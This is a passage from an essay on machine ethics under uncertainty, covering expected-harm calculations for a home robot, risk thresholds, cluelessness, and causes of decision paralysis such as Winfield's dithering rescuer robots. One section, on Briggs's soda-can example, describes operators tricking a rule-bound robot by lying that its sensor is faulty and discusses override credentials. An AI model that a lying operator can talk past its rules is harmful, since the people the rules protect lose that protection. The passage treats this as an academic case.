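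Holly Smith develops this problem through the example of another doctor, Harry, who has three possible treatments. He doesn't know the probabilities, but he knows the worst outcome of each. For the first, it is losing the use of a foot. For the other two, it is losing the use of the left or right hand, which he considers worse. A colleague who knows the probabilities tells him that the first treatment is not the best bet. Harry still doesn't know which of the other two is better, so he might sensibly choose the first anyway. A robot may be in Harry's position whenever its sensor data would support a better choice than it can work out in time.

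Mason settles on a moderate standard based on reasonable beliefs, reasonable estimates of probability and a reasonable understanding of what is valuable. That seems about right for machines too, because it doesn't require perfect reasoning or excuse a machine whose estimates are absurd.

For the home robot, the equivalent of drug A is ringing the man's daughter. Calling an ambulance straight away would be better if he has collapsed, and disturbing neither of them would be better if he is asleep. Ringing her may still be the right act because it avoids the worst mistakes. Braking in a straight line may be the equivalent for a self-driving car. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019) argues that, given how little a car will know in an emergency and how tyres grip, this is always less risky than swerving, whatever the outcome turns out to be.

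The distinction between facts and evidence also partly weakens arguments that machines can't act morally. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe a villain trying to send a runaway trolley towards some workers. You can stop her only by shooting her, but you don't know that the switch has rusted and won't move. They say that a right choice exists but that neither a human nor a robot could recognise it. This is true in the fact-relative sense, but someone who shoots her may be doing the right thing in the evidence-relative sense.

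### Judging the machine and its makers

A running machine can't act on facts that never reach it, so its designers can ask only that it respond well to the evidence it has. But if the man lay on the floor for nine hours, his daughter will care more about that than about whether the robot's estimate was reasonable. Courts also look at results. Usually nobody can sue until someone has been hurt, and in many countries a manufacturer can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care.

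These standards are useful for different purposes. In Mason's discussion, Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, and says that prescribing drug B would have been right. She isn't blaming herself, but she will test the next patient's blood. Engineers investigating an accident similarly judge the machine's act by all the facts to learn which feature it failed to detect.

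Good results can also hide a bad choice. Mason imagines driving home in the middle of the night and considering whether to speed through a quiet junction. No car is coming, but the driver can't know that. A fleet of self-driving cars could speed through junctions like this a thousand times without a crash, and its safety record would not show that the policy will eventually kill somebody.

Judging a machine also involves asking whether it should have had better evidence. Jill can't be blamed for a gap in medical knowledge, but somebody chose the home robot's sensors. If we judged the robot only by the evidence it had, its makers could improve its record by removing the camera, because a robot that can't see the floor would do nothing wrong by leaving a man lying there. This supports Lundgren's view that choosing a machine's inputs is part of the ethics of its decisions.

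We can judge the makers by what they knew or could have learned from reasonable testing. We also have to decide what counts as the machine's evidence. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had recorded her movement across the road, but its software discarded this history each time it reclassified her. The car should have braked earlier given what its sensors had recorded, though carrying on might have looked reasonable given only what the software had kept. If we judged the car only by what its software kept, designers could excuse its failure to brake by pointing to their earlier mistake of discarding the history.

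### The figure on the floor again

Suppose one in every 1,000 figures that the home robot sees lying down has collapsed. Its detector flags 95% of those who have collapsed, and it wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These figures are invented, but they would make it a good detector. Out of 100,000 sightings, we should expect:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 95 | 5 | 100 |
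| Not collapsed | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flags are correct, so if the detector flags the man, there is about a 4.5% chance that he has collapsed. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of the people who haven't collapsed, but there are so many of these people that they account for most of the flags.

Whether the robot should act on a signal that is wrong 95% of the time depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed collapse. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed collapse does 99, and let *p* be the probability that the man has collapsed. Leaving him has an expected harm of 99*p*, and calling for help has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Calling is better when 99*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 1%. Here *p* is 5%, so the robot should call.

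At 4.5%, leaving him costs about 4.5 points on average and calling costs about 0.95. The robot should call, even though the man is probably fine. If there is no flag, the chance of a collapse is about 1 in 20,000, so it should leave him alone. We can check this by adding up the costs of three policies over all 100,000 sightings:

| Policy | Missed collapses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
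| Never call | 100 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Call whenever someone is lying down | 0 | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Call when the detector flags someone | 5 | 1,998 | 2,493 |

Many systems reduce a percept to its single most likely label. A robot that does this will label the man "asleep" even after a flag, because that is 95% likely to be true. If the part of the robot that makes moral choices receives only this label, it has no reason to call anyone. It needs the probabilities, or at least a category such as "possibly collapsed".

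The result doesn't depend much on the exact figure of 99. Calling after a flag is the better choice as long as a missed collapse is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. The result depends more on where the robot works. In a yoga studio, where perhaps one figure in 10,000 has collapsed, a flagged figure would have less than a 0.5% chance of having collapsed, and the robot should not call. Calling becomes the better choice only when more than about one figure in 4,700 has collapsed. If designers use the same detector and the same rule in both places, the rule will be wrong in one of them.

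The example leaves out options such as speaking to the man first. It also assumes somebody has already decided how bad each outcome is, and philosophers disagree about whether that can be settled separately from the probabilities.

### Ideal cases first, or uncertainty from the start

Ethicists usually follow what Lundgren calls the standard approach. They first work out what to do in idealised cases where everyone knows the facts, then leave uncertainty to a theory of rational choice. On the alternative, the uncertainty approach, uncertainty changes the moral question itself, so ethicists have to consider it from the start.

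The standard approach has a clear defence in Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. Keeling uses the orthodox model of risky decisions, which has four parts:

1. There is a list of possible worlds, exactly one of which is actual. In one, a pedestrian steps into the road, and in another she doesn't.
2. The car has a list of actions, and each action has an outcome in each world.
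3. A utility function gives each outcome a number for its moral value.
4. The car gives each world a probability. It multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of its world, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total.

This is the calculation we just made for the home robot, with costs in place of utilities. On Keeling's view, trolley cases help with the third part. Calculating expected utility is pointless until we know what utility is, and ideal cases can show us what it should include. Most people think that the driver of a runaway trolley may steer away from five workers towards one, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. If harm were all that mattered, the two cases would get the same answer, so something else matters too, perhaps the difference between killing people and letting them die.

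For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether real cars ever face such a choice. Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which describes gases that don't exist but helps us understand a good deal about real ones. Suppose a car meets a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. It could brake and let him hit the crowd, or save the crowd by driving into him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, although more people would die. The model can accommodate this because an "outcome" can include the fact that the car killed someone.

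Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids object that reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts. Keeling answers that the only difference is the number of possible worlds involved, which is several for a risky choice and one for a choice with a known outcome, and that what makes an outcome good or bad is the same in both cases.

Lundgren sides with Nyholm and Smids, and with the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work they draw on. One reason is that risk itself raises moral questions. People may have a right not to be exposed to danger, and it may matter how fairly a risk is spread. Suppose men and women collapse equally often, and two detectors each miss 5% of collapses overall. One misses 5% for both sexes, while the other misses 1% of men's collapses and 9% of women's. The expected number of missed collapses is the same, but many people would object to the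 second detector.

Choosing a decision rule is also a moral matter. Mason suggests that where risks fall mainly on one person or group, it may be better to choose the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. For the home robot, the worst outcome of leaving the man is that he dies, and the worst outcome of calling is a false alarm, so maximin would make it call for help every time he took a nap. Maximin is a bad rule for the robot, but showing why requires a moral argument.

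Keeling's model also needs a complete list of possible worlds, but Lundgren points out that a machine can have false information, or lack information in ways nobody has thought of. Many discussions also assume abilities that no car has. Derek Leben, for example, supposes that a car could estimate each person's chance of survival in each possible crash. Lundgren calls this a science-fiction presumption, since a rule for a car with such abilities is little help in deciding what a car without them should do.

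Speed is a good test of the two approaches because it arises on every journey. How fast a car should pass a row of parked vans depends on how reliably it can recognise a child between them. Lundgren holds that the question has no answer until we decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. Keeling could reply that expected utility already gives the answer, because a car that recognises children less reliably should assign a higher probability to hitting one and so drive more slowly. This reply works if the car's estimate of its own reliability is accurate, but a car that has never encountered a child in fancy dress might misclassify one with high confidence.

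The most difficult case for the standard approach is a risk that causes no harm. If the robot nearly drops a man down the stairs, he may have a complaint even though he is unhurt. A trolley case with certain outcomes can't show how serious this complaint is, because nobody in it is merely put at risk. Keeling's definition of an outcome is broad enough to include the fact that someone was exposed to danger. But if an outcome includes that fact, its value depends partly on probabilities, and the two steps are no longer separate. According to Lundgren, Keeling's later doctoral thesis seems to take a different view from the paper.

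Ideal cases are still useful for finding out what matters, but they are not a test of whether a machine is ethical. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, criticises researchers who use them as one. If a system agrees with most answers to the Moral Machine survey, this shows that it can match public opinion about imaginary crashes, but not that the opinion is right or that the system would recognise a pedestrian.

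### How much risk a rule allows

Some moral rules don't seem to involve calculation. A care robot might have a rule never to lift someone with a spinal injury, since moving him could paralyse him. The robot can't be certain that a fallen man has no such injury, so a rule that allowed no risk would stop it from lifting anyone. ETHAN, the aircraft controller, comes close to allowing no risk, because its ranking ignores how small a danger is.

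The usual solution is a probability threshold. As Lundgren explains it, drawing on Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach, an act is permissible only if its probability of breaching the constraint is below the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the robot may lift a man who has a 0.5% chance of a spinal injury but not one who has a 3% chance.

This 1% is different from the 1% in the home-robot calculation. That figure came from comparing the harm two mistakes would do, and it would change if the harms did. This one belongs to a constraint, which is supposed to hold even when breaking it would do more good. But if the kitchen is on fire, it would be terrible to leave a man on the floor because his chance of a spinal injury was 3%. Lazar and Lee-Stronach criticize the standard way of setting thresholds, and one possible improvement is to let the threshold vary with the context. However, the more it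 varies with what is at stake, the more the constraint resembles the comparison of harms it was meant to limit.

A machine that repeats an act can also stay below a risk threshold every time and still be likely to cause harm. Suppose a robot in a nursing home lifts 100 people, each with an independent 0.9% chance of a spinal injury. Every lift passes a 1% threshold, but the chance of at least one injury is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. To keep the chance for the whole series below 1%, the designers would have to set the threshold for each lift at about 0.01%, and the robot would probably leave most people on the floor. The rule doesn't specify whether it applies to each act or to the policy, so the designers have to decide.

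### One choice or a hundred

A designer decides what thousands of cars will do in all their emergencies, rather than what to do in a single emergency, as a driver does. The philosopher Johanna Thoma thinks this difference in perspective is one of the main things that changes when machines replace people.

Thoma imagines a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, it will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of people saved is higher at the second accident, 1.5 compared with 1, but Thoma sees nothing immoral or irrational in choosing the first to be sure of saving someone.

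Now suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices at once, all in the same way. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at less than 0.5%. Insisting on the safe option now seems too cautious. So designers who copy how a sensible person would handle each emergency may end up with more deaths overall, while those who look at the total may build machines that take gambles a sensible person would refuse. Thoma doesn't think either approach is obviously right.

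Thoma points out that the argument for gambling assumes the 100 cases are independent. Cases handled by machines running the same software often aren't. If the 50% chance depends on whether a single map is accurate, and every rescue team uses that map, then always choosing the second accident has a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The average is still 150, but repeating the gamble no longer makes a result near that average likely. Designers therefore have more reason to be cautious about a flaw that would affect every robot on the same night than about chance events that differ from house to house, such as where a man falls.

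### Whose outcomes, and how far ahead

All these calculations depend on which effects the designers include. In the home-robot example, a false alarm cost 1 point, which might be fair if it only interrupts the daughter's dinner. But if the robot calls an ambulance instead, a stranger having a heart attack may have to wait while the crew attends to the man. Suppose counting such people raises the cost of a false alarm to 5 points. The robot should then call only if the chance of a collapse is above 5 ÷ 104, or 4.8%. A flag means the chance is 4.5%, so the robot should not call.

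The man's family bought the robot to look after him, and they might reasonably expect it to give his life more weight than a stranger's convenience, but it is harder to see why his life should outweigh a stranger's life. A health service that ran 10,000 of these robots would probably want them to count everyone who needs an ambulance. Before a machine can score predicted outcomes, as Alan Winfield's rescue robots do, someone has to decide whose outcomes it will score.

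The time limit for judging outcomes also matters, because a robot that evaluates only the next hour will miss the effects of repeated false alarms. If the man lies down ten times a day, the robot will raise a false alarm about every five days. His daughter will forgive the first few, but after some months she may stop answering. With the harms weighted as before, including her annoyance at each false alarm, calling is still worthwhile if she responds to more than about 21% of the calls. If she gets so tired of them that she switches the robot off, it will detect nothing.

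Looking further ahead brings in effects that nobody can predict. The ambulance might hold up a man on his way home, so that he and his wife conceive a child at a different moment. They will then have a different child, who will have different descendants, and one of these may start a war or cure a disease. James Lenman used the fact that we can't know such effects to argue against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends on their consequences. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online essay that shares its title with Lenman's paper, sets out the argument roughly like this:

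1. We have no idea what the long-term effects of any of our actions will be.
2. So we have no idea what reasons consequentialism gives us to act.
3. An adequate ethical theory must be able to guide us.
4. So consequentialism is not an adequate ethical theory.

The essay replies that unknown effects don't change the expected value of an act. If calling the ambulance is no more likely to lead to a war than to prevent one, these possibilities cancel out, and the choice depends on the good it does the man. Suppose calling saves one life now, and its unknown later effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives. The expected benefit is still one life, even though the chance that calling turns out better than not calling is only about 50.04%.

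We can hardly ever know whether an act was right if we judge it by all its actual results, but we have a clear answer if we judge it by the evidence. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hajek thinks that judging by actual results has an even worse problem, because it assumes there are facts about what would have happened if we had acted differently, and these may not exist. As a possible solution, he considers looking only at short-term consequences described in fairly general terms, which a robot's designers would do anyway.

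Other replies to Lenman put less weight on single acts. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) uses statistical theory to argue that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we have good reason to follow strategies based on them. This approach suits machines, which follow policies by design. In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012), Dorsey compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. We keep believing in tables even though we can't refute the sceptic, and Dorsey thinks consequentialists need be no more troubled by cluelessness.

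The cancelling argument works best when we have no reason to expect the unknown effects to go one way more than the other. Hilary Greaves calls these cases simple and contrasts them with complex ones, where the argument doesn't apply. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that this distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Even if the distinction holds, it helps the robot more than the company that makes it. For one call on one evening, it seems reasonable to treat wars and cures as equally likely. But a company that sells a million care robots may help old people stay in their own homes longer, and may also lead their children to visit less. We have good reasons to expect both effects, so we can't assume that they cancel out, and nobody knows how large either would be after thirty years.

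## Why a machine can fail to decide

A home robot that tried to trace every effect of ringing the man's daughter would still be calculating when it was too late for her to help him. This is decision paralysis, the failure to settle on an action in time to make a difference. It can happen to a machine with good sensors and sound principles, and it has at least four causes. The machine may draw too many inferences, its best options may be tied, it may have no common scale on which to compare them, or the best answer may take too long to compute. A remedy for one cause may not work for another.

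### Too many inferences

Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels* tells a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along with the battery. Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of an action before acting. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is still deducing, just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

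Dennett was illustrating the frame problem. Logicians first used the name for the technical problem of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate statement for each fact. Philosophers now often use it for the broader question of how a thinker can find the consequences that matter without first examining all those that don't.

Suppose the home robot stores 1,000 facts about the living room and has 30 possible actions. Checking whether each action changes each fact takes 30,000 steps, or half a minute at 1,000 steps a second. But facts can also matter in combination, like the positions of the battery and the bomb. Checking all 499,500 pairs of facts for every action would take more than four hours. Halving the number of facts would cut this to about one hour.

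*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (Briggs, 2012) applies the frame problem to ethics with the example of a robot in a room full of soda-can towers. The robot's one ethical rule is never to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else, so the robot refuses an order to knock it down. The operator then steers the robot in front of the red tower and tells it to go straight ahead. It drives into the cans because nobody had given it the inference that going straight would destroy the tower.

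Designers could add that inference, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple onto it. If the robot can also throw things and repaint towers, there are many more ways to trick it. A robot that tried to check them all would get stuck like R1D1. Briggs describes an armed robot under enemy attack that computes millions of ways its operators could misuse it. This is a thought experiment, but it makes a good case that even a single simple rule can require a huge number of inferences.

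The operator can also lie. Briggs imagines a robot that accepts everything it is told, so it drives into the red tower once the operator says that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. A stricter version stops accepting its operator's claims after any forbidden order. That version is useless to an operator who just forgot which tower was his, because it will reject his explanation too.

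One remedy Briggs discusses is Ronald Arkin's proposal to let a human operator override the ethical governor by entering credentials, which the system would save for later review. Arkin was worried that the governor might misjudge what is permissible, but Briggs points out that an override would also free a robot stuck in its own inferences. However, the override would give the decision to the operator, who may be the person trying to trick the robot. Briggs also suggests that the robot could estimate how far it can trust its operator and spend less effort checking the orders of a trustworthy one. This would limit the search, but the robot would need a good way to estimate trust.

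Today's language models pick out relevant consequences from learned patterns rather than deriving them one by one from a list of rules, so they are less likely to fail as R1D1 did. A model that read Dennett's story would probably mention the bomb at once. But a model can still overlook a relevant consequence, as R1 did.

The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons think the frame problem has implications for moral principles. People are good at noticing what is relevant, but nobody has written rules that let a computer do it the same way. Horgan and Timmons infer that people can master morality without exceptionless general principles, and they take this as support for the view that no such principles capture all of morality. The argument is more convincing about how people think than about morality itself. Such principles could exist even if people don't use them, just as equations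 describe the motion of a ball that a child catches without solving them.

### One rescuer and two people in danger

A machine can also get stuck when it considers very few options. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a robot designed to stop people from falling into a hole. It predicts the outcome of each action it could take and scores the danger to itself and to the human, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. The researchers illustrate the scores with four actions:

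| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that leaves the human in the least danger. Here it should move ahead and to the right, because a slow collision is much better for the human than a fall.

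The researchers tested this rule with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One was the rescuer, and others stood in for people. The hole was a virtual square 60 centimetres across, which the rescuer could detect and the others could not. Every half second, software called a consequence engine simulated what might happen next. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of events in each half second. The researchers chose to simulate each action for 10 seconds, which left time to test about 30 actions, each a move to a different point near the hole and the rescuer's goal.

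The robot avoided Dennett's problem because it considered only those 30 moves. But the researchers had to decide in advance what the simulation would contain, and the robot could not respond if its environment changed.

On its own, the rescuer avoided the hole in every run. When one other robot was heading for the hole, the rescuer came close enough to make it turn away every time, then continued to its own goal. The researchers next sent two robots towards the hole from equal distances. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. The rescuer saved both robots in 3 runs (9%), one in 16 and neither in 14 (42%). With so few runs, the true rate of saving neither could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 59%.

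The rescuer finished its calculations on time, but it made a new choice every half second without any memory of the last one, so it would start towards one robot and then turn towards the other. Winfield wrote in a post that it "changes its mind", but later told a reader that this was too anthropomorphic and that the robot had only changed its decision. Press reports gave the impression of a robot lost in thought. The headline of Rutkin's (2014) New Scientist story, *Ethical trap*, described it as "paralysed by choice of who to save", and Giant Freakin Robot's *Asimov's First Law In Action* said that it had pondered for so long that both of the other robots were lost.

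The danger scores show why the rescuer had no stable preference. Suppose that heading for one robot gives a danger of 4 to that robot and 10 to the other. Heading for the other reverses the scores, so the total is 14 either way. A tiny change in position can then change which robot the rescuer chooses. At the speeds the researchers used, the rescuer could move about 5 centimetres in half a second, and the others about 3.5. If it went one way for half a second and then back for half a second, it would be where it started, while the other two would each be about 7 centimetres closer to the hole.

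Chance broke the tie in many of the successful runs. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same time, so the simulation sometimes detected danger to one robot before the other, and the rescuer set off in time to save the first. If the rescuer was quick enough, it could then go back for the other.

The rescuer had no memory so that it could correct errors in its predictions. Its simulation assumed that the other robots would move in a straight line, which they never quite did, and starting afresh every half second corrected this error as the rescuer got closer. This made it reliable when one robot was in danger, but it also made it dither when two robots needed rescuing.

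Tossing a coin would not be enough to fix this. A robot that tossed one every half second for 10 seconds to choose between moving left and right would typically end up about 22 centimetres from where it started. If it tossed the coin once and kept going, it would cover a metre in the same time. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already thought of committing to a random choice. In *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot faced with an exact tie chooses at random and then sticks to its choice. Designers would probably want a slightly weaker rule that lets the robot switch when the other option becomes clearly better, for example if one of the people in danger turns away from the hole unaided.

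The researchers left out any rule for choosing which of the two people to save because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma and thought that ethicists, not engineers, should choose such a rule. This is a good reason if one person is a child and the other an adult. It is less persuasive when the two are identical, since saving either would be better than saving nobody.

Later versions also dithered. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports five trials of the same dilemma with small humanoid NAO robots. In three of them, the rescuer set off towards one robot and then switched to the other. It reconsidered about once a second, which Winfield says made it "pathologically indecisive". Switching does not always prevent a rescue, and *Could we make a moral machine?* (Winfield, 2016) includes a clip in which the indecisive robot can save both. *An architecture for ethical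 robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Winfield and Vanderelst) sets out a design that relies on simulations instead of checking logical statements. In some experiments the rescuer could also call out "danger!" and leave the other robot alone if it replied that it had understood. This might break some ties, because a person who knows about the hole may not need rescuing.

Two machines can also block each other. Winfield describes an experiment in which two robots with consequence engines approached each other head-on, each predicting that the other would keep going straight. They passed easily in four of five runs. In the other, they turned into each other's path and briefly blocked each other, as people sometimes do on a pavement, before getting past. All these results come from small numbers of laboratory trials. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why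 we probably shouldn't*, says there are still no ethical robots in the real world.

### Buridan's principle

A better program could have prevented most of the rescuer's failures, but no program can remove every trace of indecision. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proved this for any machine whose behaviour is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in where it starts makes only a small change in where it is later. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, starts from an old story about an ass that starves to death because it is exactly halfway between two bales of hay. The principle is that a choice between separate options, based on an input that can vary continuously, cannot be guaranteed within any fixed time. The proof goes like this:

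1. One bale is at position 0 and the other at position 1, and the ass starts somewhere between them.
2. Choose any time limit, such as a week. An ass that starts at 0 will still be at 0 after a week, and one that starts at 1 will still be at 1.
3. If we move the starting point gradually from 0 to 1, the position after a week must also change gradually from 0 to 1, without jumping.
4. So there is a range of starting points from which the ass is still between the bales after a week.

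This range may be so small that no ass ever starves. But an ass has days to choose, while a driver at a railway crossing may have only seconds. He will cross safely if he arrives long before the train, and wait if he arrives after it. By the same argument, there must be some arrival times at which he hesitates and is on the track when the train comes. Lamport says nobody knows whether this has caused real accidents, partly because investigators have never looked for it.

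Telling the driver to stop whenever he can't decide doesn't help, because he then has to decide whether he can decide, which raises the same problem. Random disturbances don't solve it either. They make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but if the ball lands near the edge by accident, they are as likely to keep it there as to knock it off.

Extra time reduces the risk of failing to decide in time. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can slow down enough to stop before he reaches it, so he won't hit it even if he takes a while to choose a side. Computer designers face the same problem when a signal from another device arrives just as the computer is checking for it. A wire that should carry either 0 or 5 volts may carry 2.5, which some circuits read as a 0 and others as a 1. Designers give the circuit a little longer to settle, since the chance that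 it still hasn't settled falls exponentially with time.

Suppose a circuit starts with a random lean between −1 and 1, the lean doubles every nanosecond, and the circuit has decided when the lean reaches either end. The chance that it is still undecided is about 0.1% after 10 nanoseconds and about one in a billion after 30.

The 14 rescues failed because the robot's computer compared its options again every half second. Lamport's principle doesn't explain these failures, since the computer could compare the options without difficulty. If it had kept to its first choice, only the tiny risk that Lamport describes would have remained.

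### Options with no common scale

Choosing at random is reasonable when two options are equally good, but it is harder to accept when they are good in different ways. One of Jean-Paul Sartre's students had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home to look after his mother. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses this example to explain incommensurability, in which neither option is better than the other but they aren't equally good either.

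The usual test of whether two options are equally good is to improve one slightly. If they are, the improvement should make that option the better choice. Winfield's rescuer, for example, should choose the robot that it can save with a slightly gentler collision. But if Sartre's student learned that he would be a little more useful to the Free French than he had thought, he would probably still be torn. Some philosophers think that in such cases one option is better and we don't know which. Wang disagrees and thinks the choice could be hard even for someone who knew exactly what would happen.

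Many conflicts between duties may be like this. Suppose the old man falls, gets up unhurt and asks the home robot not to tell his daughter. The robot can protect his safety by telling her or respect his privacy by keeping quiet. Wang argues that today's AI agents can't recognise such a choice as hard, because they are optimisers. Most give each objective a weight and add up the scores, so one option always scores higher or the two tie. Others list every option that no alternative beats on all counts. But this method doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. The list could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, since each is better than the other in some respect.

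Wang suggests giving an agent several sets of weights, each of which is a permissible way to balance its objectives. If they all favour the same option, the agent has a preference, and if they conflict, the choice is hard. Suppose telling the daughter scores 8 for safety and 2 for privacy, while keeping quiet scores 3 for safety and 7 for privacy. Three sets of weights give these totals:

| Weight on safety | Weight on privacy | Tell her | Keep quiet |
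|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 55% | 45% | 5.3 | 4.8 |

A robot that used only the middle row would find the two options tied. If telling her scored slightly higher for safety, at 8.2, the robot would tell her. With all three rows, the choice would still be hard, because keeping quiet would still score higher under the first set of weights. But if the man had hit his head, so that telling her scored 10 for safety and keeping quiet scored 0, telling her would score higher under all three sets.

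Someone would have to decide which weights are permissible, and Wang has not tested whether the method works in practice. The method also creates a new way for an agent to get stuck, because an agent that detects the conflict needs something to do next. An ordinary optimiser would treat the hard choice as if it were easy and pick an option.

Wang considers three ways for the agent to resolve the conflict: asking a person, choosing at random, or changing its own objectives. The home robot could ask the man to reconsider, though it could hardly ask his daughter without revealing his secret. Choosing at random is quick and easy, but neither the man nor his daughter is likely to be happy with a decision made that way. Wang thinks that people resolve some hard choices by deliberating until they come to prefer one option, and that no known technology lets machines revise their objectives in a comparable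 way. Machines that could do this might revise their objectives in ways that nobody wanted.

The choice of method should depend partly on how much time there is to decide. Wang points out that a self-driving car would be useless, and perhaps dangerous, if it handed every hard choice to its passenger. By contrast, people can decide in advance how far a donated liver should travel to reach a sicker patient. In one study Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for distributing livers, identified those that were worse than another on some measures and better on none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once they choose a policy, the ranking of patients for each liver is automatic.

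Language models can label a choice as hard, but Wang doubts that they are really choosing, because they predict text and don't weigh objectives of their own. That doubt seems less important when a model controls a robot, since its output then determines whether the daughter finds out. Wang also points out, more usefully, that no study has shown that these models can distinguish a hard choice from an equal or uncertain one. If a model classes a choice as hard only because it has no information about whether the man hit his head, the robot should ask him before doing anything at random. Training a model on people's choices may not teach it to tell these cases apart, because someone who chose Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it or may just have picked one.

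### Too many combinations

Even if every option can be scored on a single scale and none tie, a machine may be unable to find the best one in time. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) explains why with a salad bar. If you like pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes separately but hate them together, you can't make the best salad by judging each ingredient on its own. You have to consider combinations, and 30 ingredients can make 1,073,741,823 salads. Imagining them all, at one a second, would take about 34 years.

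The home robot may have a similar problem if it can take 30 different measures when someone falls. Unlocking the front door helps if an ambulance is coming, but otherwise it may only make it easier for burglars to get in. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second could go through every combination of 30 measures in about a second, but 50 measures would take 13 days and 60 about 37 years. A computer 1,000 times as fast could consider only about 10 more measures in the same time.

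Computer scientists generally call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. Finding the best salad is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no fast method can solve every case of such a problem, though nobody has proved it. Some problems are undecidable, which means no method can solve every case, however long it runs.

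Stenseke looks for these difficulties in three kinds of moral theory. A machine that judges acts by their outcomes has to consider combinations of actions, work out causes and plan in surroundings it can only partly observe. A machine that follows rules has to apply general rules to particular cases, reason logically and predict how others will respond. A machine that learns good character from experience may need too many examples. Stenseke finds that most of the problems these theories pose are intractable, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

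This conclusion applies to machines that must always find the best answer, and the results describe the worst cases. Many ordinary cases may be much easier, and a machine can often find a good answer without finding the best one. Winfield's robot considered about 30 destinations. If it had planned a new destination for every half second of the next 10 seconds, it would have had 30²⁰ plans to compare, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. Searching only the 30 or so single destinations was enough to save one robot every time.

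People can't do these calculations either, and Stenseke suggests that we can use complexity to judge what a moral theory may reasonably expect of anyone. A doctor who has two minutes to treat a patient isn't at fault for failing to compare a billion combinations of drugs. Similarly, designers can program a machine to keep the best option it has found and use it when time runs out. A large problem then makes the machine's choice less reliable but doesn't stop it from choosing.

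### The halting problem and the timer

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) argues that some machines might never finish their moral reasoning. The argument relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. If one could, we could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite.

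Passamonti applies this result to machines that learn their moral principles from examples:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation and in time.
2. Nobody can tell from the inside of a machine that has learned from examples how it will behave in new situations.
3. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" could determine with certainty whether it will reach a decision.
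4. So nobody can guarantee that it will always decide.
5. So it is not a moral agent.

Passamonti's example is a military drone on its way to bomb enemy aircraft. At the last moment, it detects civilians gathering near the target. It must decide whether to abort the mission, but it may never finish calculating. Meanwhile, it keeps acting on its last decision, so it may bomb the civilians without having decided to.

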